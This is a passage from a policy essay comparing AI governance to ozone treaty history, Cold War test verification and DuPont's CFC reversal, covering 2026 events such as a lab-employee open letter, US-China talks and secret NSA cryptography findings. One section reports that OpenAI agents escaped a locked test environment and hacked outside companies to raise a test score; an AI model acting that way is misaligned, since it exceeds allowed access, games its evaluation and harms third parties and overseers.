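In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that even a real race would not justify lower safety standards. Their historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and approved of Truman's decision to use the bomb. During the Cold War, Starr helped found modern risk analysis. He proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accept in routine life, about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts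 should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it.

Khlaaf and Myers West believe that AI companies have abandoned this tradition and use talk of a "purported" arms race and speculative existential risks to set their own standards. They warn that armed forces that rush to adopt unreliable models will give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. In the illustration, building quickly could then leave a country at a greater disadvantage than waiting.

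Their history is less reassuring than it looks, because Starr's limit applied to civilian power stations. The weapons plants, where rivalry with the Soviet Union mattered most, could be much less careful. In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington state deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air to help learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production.

### Taking both threats seriously

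On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

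The full text of the open letter, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not name China or any other rival. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter treats the technology as the danger and competition as the reason nobody deals with it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

Extending the illustration shows why someone could believe in both threats and still want limits. Suppose two states each have a project that adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of harm to each state, and that being the only state without a system does 200 units of harm. A state that holds back alone is worse off by 100 units. If both hold back, each avoids 200 units of expected harm and neither falls behind.

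If one state kept the agreement while the other secretly built a system, the first would face 100 in expected harm and 200 in disadvantage. Its expected loss from the agreement is therefore 300 times the chance that the other cheats, compared with 200 from an open race, so the agreement is better as long as that chance is below two-thirds. However, each side would be tempted to cheat if it valued having the only system at more than the 100 in expected harm that its own project would add. This is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts so much weight on verification in its proposal for a coalition, led by the United States and China, to restrict large-scale training and dangerous research.

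Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly expressed both beliefs within days. Shortly before the July letter, he warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States and called for a crackdown on Chinese-style, industrial-scale copying of models (Willison, 2026). He then signed the letter. The two positions are consistent if he wants joint limits and opposes unilateral ones, although his company could also gain from restrictions on its competitors.

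The letter was a request for tools and did not commit any signer to a limit. The Center for American Progress notes that it left the pacing mechanisms undefined. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it understated the danger, while thezvi thought the wording had to be vague to attract so many signatures. Even so, in an early count, only about 4 percent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, ranging from 9.8 percent at Anthropic to 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Senior researchers were much better represented.

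Governments have begun to treat the threat from AI separately from the threat from a rival. During Xi's September visit, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what both now call "super intelligence", and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) adds that the White House did not define an incident, and that Kratsios insisted the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

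In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect this agreement. The agreement limits how the two countries use AI, but it does not slow the development of more capable models. It may also have been easy to make, since neither leader seemed to want to let a machine start a major operation. An agreement to delay a model that one side thought would put it ahead would be a much harder test of whether governments can act on the threats from the technology and from a rival at the same time.

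### What evidence could change policy

Officials are most likely to see the technology as the threat when a domestic system causes harm and no foreign power is involved. Two events in 2026 nearly fit this description. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. The company paused its model training.

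Similar accidents in China would strengthen the case by showing that the problem was not limited to one company's or one country's methods. The new incident channel could provide this evidence if both governments used it candidly. A Chinese decision to hold back a strong model would also help, because it would suggest that an American delay would not simply give China the lead.

Other discoveries would push policy the opposite way. Proof that China had a secret project to build superintelligence would raise D, as would a damaging attack by the Chinese state using its own models. Reliable evidence that developers could control their most advanced systems would lower p and make restraint seem less necessary.

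Some events support both descriptions. If criminals use a freely available Chinese model to break into a hospital's computers, one official may blame China and another may blame the release of a model with such abilities. If the attack would have been no harder with an equally capable American model, the capability is the problem, and rules that apply only to Chinese models would miss much of the danger.

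More evidence about accidents may still not change an official's decision, because large parts of D have nothing to do with a military rival. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. An official who puts p at 6 percent and D at 200 would choose to build, and would still build if another incident doubled p to 12 percent. Evidence that lowered the official's estimate of D to 50 would reverse the decision even if p stayed at 6 percent.

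## Open ozone science and classified AI evaluation

Evidence of a danger can help bring about an agreement only if other governments believe it. In the 1980s, officials in Washington, Brussels and Moscow could all read the same published assessments of the ozone layer. Some of the most important evidence about AI is now secret, and few people outside the American government and a handful of companies have seen it.

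### How ozone findings reached the negotiators

In the early 1980s, governments could choose among several competing assessments of ozone science and quote whichever suited them. NASA, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and other sponsors then organized a joint assessment. About 150 scientists from 11 countries prepared it, and WMO published it in early 1986. The scientists estimated that if CFC emissions continued at the 1980 rate, the ozone layer would shrink by about 9 percent by the second half of the twenty-first century.

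In April 1987 UNEP brought modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, to test possible treaty limits in their separate computer models. The results were similar enough for the modellers to rank the chemicals by how much ozone each destroyed. This weakened the European case for limiting only the two main CFCs before negotiators returned to the issue in Geneva later that month.

Open publication also helped scientists catch mistakes. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* credits Shigeru Chubachi with reporting unusually low ozone over a Japanese Antarctic station in 1984, a year before the British paper on the ozone hole. NASA's satellites had also recorded the loss, but the agency's software had flagged the readings as probable errors. After the British paper came out, NASA researchers rechecked their archived data and confirmed the hole.

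The cause of the ozone hole was still uncertain when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA had organized with WMO, UNEP and other agencies, largely settled the question by concluding that CFCs were the main cause. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, changed its position within two weeks. The panel also found that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes, where most people in rich countries live, had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986. It rejected a claim of a much larger worldwide loss because the satellite instrument that supplied the data had degraded in orbit.

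### The duty to review the controls

Article 6 of the protocol required governments to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They had to convene expert panels at least a year before each review.

The first review led to much stricter limits. In 1989 the scientific panel reported that the atmosphere contained about three parts per billion of chlorine, and that this would at least double during the next century even if every country obeyed the protocol. The technology panel, which included engineers from companies that used CFCs, found that industry could cut the main CFCs by at least 95 percent by 2000. In London in June 1990, governments replaced the planned 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Better substitutes also made the decision easier, but Article 6 required officials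 to meet and respond to the findings.

The scientific panel still works in much the same way. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, from the American ocean and weather agency NOAA, names four co-chairs, from the University of York, the University of Rwanda, NASA and NOAA. NOAA's published timetable for the 2026 assessment schedules an external review in April and gives June 1 as the deadline for journals to accept every paper the assessment cites. The panel met in Geneva in July to finalize its work, and the full report was due at the end of the year. Between assessments, the co-chairs tell governments about important new findings, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting*. UNEP posts the panels' reports online.

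The last complete assessment, UNEP's *scientific assessment ozone layer depletion 2022*, reports that countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* says the assessment panel expected Arctic ozone to recover by 2045, about two decades before Antarctic ozone.

Researchers have since found a weakness in the treaty. The protocol does not limit chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent of them would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that these emissions are slowing the recovery.

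Open measurements can also expose cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although all production should have stopped by 2010. Researchers using stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

### Open assessments of AI

The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. It grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They summarize published research and do not recommend policies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and report every year. The United States voted against the list of members.

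These groups have less influence than the ozone panels because no treaty obliges governments to act on their findings, or even to discuss them. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military AI. Both groups depend mostly on what companies and governments choose to publish. They also have to work quickly, because AI changes too fast for the four-year cycle that suits the ozone layer. Four years before December 2026, OpenAI had only just released ChatGPT.

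Governments have published some of their own tests. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes released joint results for an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, including their performance on hacking and biology tasks. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones. If a government published only its rivals' failures, few people abroad would believe that it was concerned about the technology itself.

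### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Other government work on AI is classified, including the NSA's tests of models' hacking abilities and an annex to Biden's 2024 memorandum. The NSA has also spent months using AI to look for flaws in cryptographic standards and has kept the results secret, according to press reports summarized in KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026).

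The public learned a little about this work on December 2, when the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to replace their encryption faster. Most of the internet relies on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Newer "post-quantum" standards should resist such a machine. The NSA said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some systems already in use, and The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) reported this abroad. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

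On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected.

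Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The agency was considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a first look at any important findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. According to the article, which interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, the companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The NSA had also privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, although Trump's June order ruled out a mandatory licence.

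If these reports are right, a security agency got companies to stop work on a capability they could have kept developing. This is some of the best evidence from AI that security agencies can deliver restraint, but it is hard to verify. Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused, while VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had.

### What secrecy does to an agreement

One government can arrange a pause in private without outside proof, but an international agreement needs evidence that rivals will accept. A Chinese official who hears that American models have weakened the internet's cryptography has to trust the NSA, whose job includes breaking other countries' codes. The official might wonder whether the agency wants foreigners to adopt standards it can already break. In 2014 NIST withdrew a random-number generator the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents suggested the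 agency had put a backdoor in it.

Even friendly governments did not all get the same information. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). European Union officials had to assess the risk and calm the public with little reliable information, according to a Politico story summarized in Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). Britain's confirmation makes the claim more credible, but China is unlikely to accept the word of a close American intelligence partner.

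Secrecy also prevents outside scientists from correcting mistakes. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) contrasts the secret findings with research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, that Anthropic published on November 30. Outside cryptographers examined the published work and judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. They had only clues about the secret findings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA wanted replaced and inferred that the problem might be in 256-bit elliptic curves. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA was affected too, and a former NSA official thought everyone was reading too much into the warnings. As Soghoian understands it, those who knew the answer were sworn to secrecy.

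The uncertainty caused problems. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply, and a government official felt the need to say in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) that people did not have to hoard food. Soghoian worries that organizations will replace their encryption in a hurry and break important systems. However, Segal, in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, puts more of the blame on AI hype and social media, since the government had said plainly that there was no immediate crisis. He considers the cooperation between the companies and the government a good sign. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) agreed that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to switch quickly.

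The third difficulty is setting a common threshold. Scientists in any country can check the weights that the Montreal Protocol assigns to the chemicals it limits. An AI treaty might forbid companies to release models above a certain level of hacking ability. The NSA already applies such a threshold, but its process is classified, and China could hardly accept a limit without knowing how the Americans measured hacking ability. But publishing every test question would let developers train their models to do well or badly on the test.

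### The case for secrecy

Knowing how chlorine destroys ozone did not help anyone carry out an attack, so scientists could publish everything. In cryptography, a description of the attack may be all a spy or criminal needs. Security researchers routinely give a software company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, but replacing encryption across the internet takes years. The danger can outlast the replacement, because someone who has recorded messages sent under the old encryption may be able to read them later.

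Anthropic has published cryptographic attacks when it thought the risk was low. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

How long a discovery is worth keeping secret depends on how soon someone else will make it. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers in Finland and China used Chinese models to help find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to withstand future computers. These are apparently different from the weaknesses the American companies found, but they show that useful AI research on cryptography is also happening elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing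 legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### How rivals shared data on nuclear tests

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union found ways to share evidence about nuclear tests without revealing how their bombs worked. A treaty they signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

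Seismologists outside the government objected that American officials were relying too heavily on experience from Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The same bomb produces a stronger signal at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in explosive power, an extra 0.3 makes a bomb look about 2.5 times as powerful as it is, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 375.

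The critics could make this argument because earthquake records were public. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions at close range, which gave both sides a known test to check their formulas against. The treaty took effect two years later. Better relations under Gorbachev probably mattered more, but the measurements removed a technical reason for refusing the treaty. Today a network of about 300 stations and laboratories, including some in the United States, Russia and China, sends data to Vienna for all members of the 1996 test-ban treaty, which is still not in force.

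Scientists abroad could record seismic waves from Soviet nuclear tests without asking permission, and they can measure CFCs in the air the same way. AI is harder to monitor because a model produces no comparable signal. To test an unreleased model, scientists need access from the company that owns it.

### What governments could publish

Governments could still separate evidence of a danger from instructions for causing it.

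| Finding | Use to other governments | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| A model's overall score on a hacking test, with the margin of error | Helps them agree on a threshold | Low |
| An attack on an algorithm that nobody uses | Lets their experts check what AI can do | Low |
| The name of a weakened algorithm in wide use | Shows what to replace first | Moderate, because attackers learn where to look |
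| A working attack on that algorithm | Allows a complete check | High |

The algorithm's name is the hardest case. Keeping it secret may have gained some time, but the NSA's own guidance gave Valsorda enough to make an informed guess. Operators without his expertise had less to work with than a capable attacker.

Researchers can sometimes prove that an attack works without describing it. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the HAWK attack is easy to verify because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can recover secret keys. A company that wanted to hide its code could ask Chinese cryptographers to create public keys, then send back the matching secret keys. This would not work for an attack that required too much computation to carry out. The AES result is also harder to verify, because it only makes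 an attack faster. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts must still check that it proves the right statement.

The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 may eventually show whether classification is slowing agreement. The clearest sign that it is would be a record of negotiators dropping a limit they had supported because one side would not show its evidence. Other signs would be that the two governments agreed sooner on dangers with public evidence than on similar dangers with secret evidence, or that stalled talks resumed after a government declassified its tests.

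So far the public evidence points to obstacles besides classification. Officials in both countries could read about the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, but their governments did not agree to limit any model when they set up the dialogue two months later.

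## DuPont's turn on CFCs and AI companies' security arguments

The makers of a dangerous product can do a lot to help or hinder limits on it. In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It resisted regulation for more than a decade, then supported a treaty and finally a complete phase-out. AI companies have cited competition with China as a reason to regulate them less, but by late 2026 several of their chief executives were asking for a slowdown.

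### DuPont's opposition and its 1986 shift

In June 1975 DuPont promised in a *New York Times* advertisement to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. About two weeks later a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace. DuPont and other chemical companies paid $3 million to $5 million for academic research and asked officials to delay regulation for two or three years while the research continued. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), the fullest study of the company's motives, reports that DuPont also warned of the cost to industries that employed more than 200,000 Americans.

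DuPont's customers acted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. This put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. American producers then had more factories than they needed, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for over a decade.

When EPA proposed wider controls in 1980, DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*) but stopped funding the work once the threat of regulation faded. Producers also made up for lost aerosol sales by promoting new uses, such as CFC-113 in electronics and aerospace, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the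 Path*.

By the mid-1980s CFC production was growing again. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to test what continued growth would do to the ozone layer, and found significant losses in almost every scenario. That September DuPont published a statement supporting a treaty to limit worldwide emissions. It still saw no immediate danger at current levels, but said nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It estimated substitutes could be available in about five years if companies had a reason to produce them.

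EPA was pressing for a CFC phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty to thirty. DuPont accepted the Montreal Protocol's 50 percent cut partly because it expected American rules to be stricter without a treaty.

### The reversal of March 1988

In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of ozone policy. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on March 4. He wrote that the company stood by its 1975 promise, but that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

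McFarland was the only panel member from industry, so when Heckert wrote his letter, at least one person at DuPont probably knew much of what the panel had found. McFarland may have had to keep the results confidential. Once the report was public, he and Steed recommended ending nearly all production, and senior managers agreed within a week.

By August, DuPont was aiming to stop making the two main CFCs by 2000, which went well beyond the cut the treaty required (The Christian Science Monitor, *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*). But it resisted going faster, testifying in January 1990 that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption" (quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy website). In October 1991, after UN agencies found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, DuPont adopted 1996 as its own target (Los Angeles Times,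 *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, 1991).

### Science, reputation and profit

DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody mentioned the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. The dates partly support this account, since the company's 1988 and 1991 decisions both came soon after new findings. Science explains the 1986 shift less well, because researchers were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole and DuPont's new analysis depended as much on rising production as on atmospheric chemistry.

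Fear of regulation and concern for reputation also mattered. In 1986, Steed and the head of the Alliance believed that strict American rules would come unless the industry acted first. In 1988, DuPont's vice-president for external affairs argued that if the company hesitated, a competitor would announce its withdrawal and take the credit. There is less evidence that DuPont feared lawsuits. A person with skin cancer would have struggled to prove that ozone loss had caused it, let alone whose CFCs were responsible.

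The third explanation is that DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. EPA's draft Senate testimony of May 1987 gives the prices DuPont expected to charge for the substitutes once it was making them on a large scale.

| Existing chemical | Price per pound | Possible substitute | Expected price per pound | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | about $0.70 | FC134a | $2 to $4 | 2.9 to 5.7 times |
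| CFC-11 | $0.60 | CFC-123 | $1.25 to $2.50 | 2.1 to 4.2 times |

If FC134a sold for $2 a pound, DuPont could have matched its revenue from CFC-12 by selling 35 percent as much of the substitute. At $4, it would have needed to sell less than 18 percent as much. Profits were less certain, because the substitutes cost more to make and required hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants. Even so, Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC business, saw "a tremendous market potential" in the coming controls.

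The EPA had asked a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists from four countries why nobody was selling the substitutes. The panel, which included people from industry, blamed the lack of a market for more expensive chemicals, not technical or environmental barriers. It believed that only worldwide regulation could create that market, and companies could then sell the new chemicals within six years. Makers of cars and refrigerators said they could accept a much higher price because the coolant was a small part of what their products cost. Makers of rigid foam were more worried.

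The panel also rejected the idea that any company would gain a monopoly, since producers around the world could use several methods. This weakens the argument that DuPont expected unusually high profits. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that each large producer planned to specialize in particular compounds, which would have limited competition, and that smaller producers in developing countries could not keep up.

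Profit alone cannot explain the timing. Substitutes were already more expensive than CFCs in 1980, when DuPont was about to shelve its research on them. Customers would not pay several times as much while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont could profit from substitutes only if a limit applied to every producer. The ozone hole made such a limit likely. The most convincing account is that science and public alarm brought regulation closer, and that DuPont's work on substitutes gave it a reason to help shape the rules instead of fighting them.

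The strategy was risky. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in 1988 that one promising solvent had proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Electronics companies then switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

### What AI companies asked for on security grounds

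In March 2025, AI companies sent the White House their advice on a national AI plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's claim that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. Both companies wanted the federal government to override state AI laws and protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted material. OpenAI argued that America could lose the race if Chinese developers had data that American developers could not use.

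In its submission, Anthropic also treated China as a rival but drew different conclusions. It asked for tighter controls on chip exports and more government testing of models for national-security risks. Security arguments can therefore support more regulation as well as less, and a company can choose the argument that suits its business or its beliefs.

Companies also relaxed their own limits on military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, though it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It had made the promise in 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage. Google's leaders explained the change partly by saying democracies should lead in AI.

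That summer the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The money was a small part of their business. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, so even the full amount would have been about 1.5 percent of that. Freedom from state laws, access to data and help with building data centres were probably worth much more. Anthropic did not give the Pentagon everything it wanted, and its insistence on limits led to a court fight with the government.

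*Mutually Assured Deregulation* concludes that the case for giving up regulation persists because it serves powerful interests. The submissions are consistent with this, but a company can also profit from a true warning. Better evidence would be a company that changed its account of the Chinese threat when its commercial interests had changed but the facts about China had not.

In 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. But in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. By September 2026 he was supporting a slowdown.

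### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

Amodei (2026) called for that slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked outside companies. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments help companies coordinate their pace, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. He said this would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

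Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). But PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington.

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

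- assessments of the risks of frontier models
- testing and auditing
- evaluators inside the companies
- a speed limit on using new models to build better ones
- government power over the pace of frontier development

He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Anthropic also restrained itself in two ways without other companies. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

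But the sacrifice was small. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not expect the plan to seriously harm the company.

The gap between Anthropic's own wait and its proposed law resembles DuPont's position in 1986. Each company was willing to accept more restraint if its competitors had to do the same. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage. A treaty could bind the British and French companies it worried about. AI companies worry about Chinese developers, whom American law cannot bind, so the same fear of losing ground more easily becomes an argument against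 domestic limits.

Critics who want more restraint say Amodei has given too much weight to this fear. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

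### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or one company in it, bends rules to its own advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan, according to the same Axios report. In October he had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected the bill to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

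He has a point about fixed thresholds. Suppose a training run of that size costs $40 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. In four years the same run would cost $10 million, which many more start-ups could afford, although their models would no longer be near the frontier. Compliance is also a greater burden for small companies. A $5 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a company with $20 million in the bank. Congress could fix much of this by raising the threshold over time or tying it to what models can do.

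Karpf, who opposes deregulation, is also suspicious of Amodei's position. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as capture. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stronger safety laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. A limit on using new models to build better ones would also bind the leading companies first. But Amodei also supports three chip-control bills that would hold back Chinese competitors.

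The charge does not settle whether the plan is good. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, and those limits still protected the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between environmentalists and companies that gain from regulation coalitions of "the green and the greedy", and advise regulators to look for them. A practical test is whether a rule would reduce the danger even if the company that proposed it gained nothing. Independent evaluators and a waiting period could pass this test, but a threshold that mostly caught small companies with harmless models would not.

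Amodei's proposals have had little effect so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### What could play the part of a substitute

CFC makers and AI companies had different things to gain from limits.

| | CFC producers in the late 1980s | Frontier AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing business | Mature, with low profits on the main products | Growing fast and dependent on better models |
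| Possible gain from security arguments | Little, since the main competitors were in allied countries | Contracts, looser rules and controls on foreign rivals |
| Possible gain from shared limits | A market for more expensive chemicals | Time for safety work without losing customers to a rival |
| Replacement product | Known compounds that still needed testing | No agreed equivalent |

The closest equivalent to FC134a would be a model that does the same work as today's best systems and that outsiders can show to be safe. A law requiring such proof could create a market for the model, and the company with the best safety methods would gain most. Amodei hopes companies will compete on safety even without a law. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies become more interested in adopting it.

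The history of CFCs partly supports this hope. Consumers abandoned CFC sprays voluntarily because cheap alternatives were available, but substitutes for CFC refrigerants stayed in the laboratory until governments agreed on controls. Competition on safety may likewise spread practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing test results, but it is less likely to persuade companies to give up months of progress.

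It is also unclear how close AI companies are to a substitute. Chemists knew in 1987 that FC134a contained no chlorine and so could not destroy ozone the way CFCs did. No comparable fact about an AI model would show that it is safe. Amodei believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks researchers are much further from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If Lifland is right, a law that required proof of safety would in effect pause development for a long time, and companies would have much less reason to support it than DuPont had to support the Montreal Protocol.

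A safe model might also have its own dangers. Some of DuPont's early substitutes still damaged the ozone layer, and FC134a turned out to be a powerful greenhouse gas. A model that passes every test for loss of control could still help a criminal break into a bank, because that danger comes from the ability customers are paying for.

Companies could also sell existing models for longer. If every company had to wait before training a successor, each could keep earning money from its current products and spend less on development. This needs no technical breakthrough, but companies that agreed to it privately might break competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination need government support. Waiting would also suit companies with large profits better than those that rely on investors' hopes for the next model.

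A shared delay could enrich the companies already at the frontier, much as limits on CFCs threatened to enrich the companies still allowed to make them. Congress responded in 1990 with a tax on CFCs that took part of the windfall, and it could tax AI companies' windfall in the same way.

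## Emergency powers and environmental statutes

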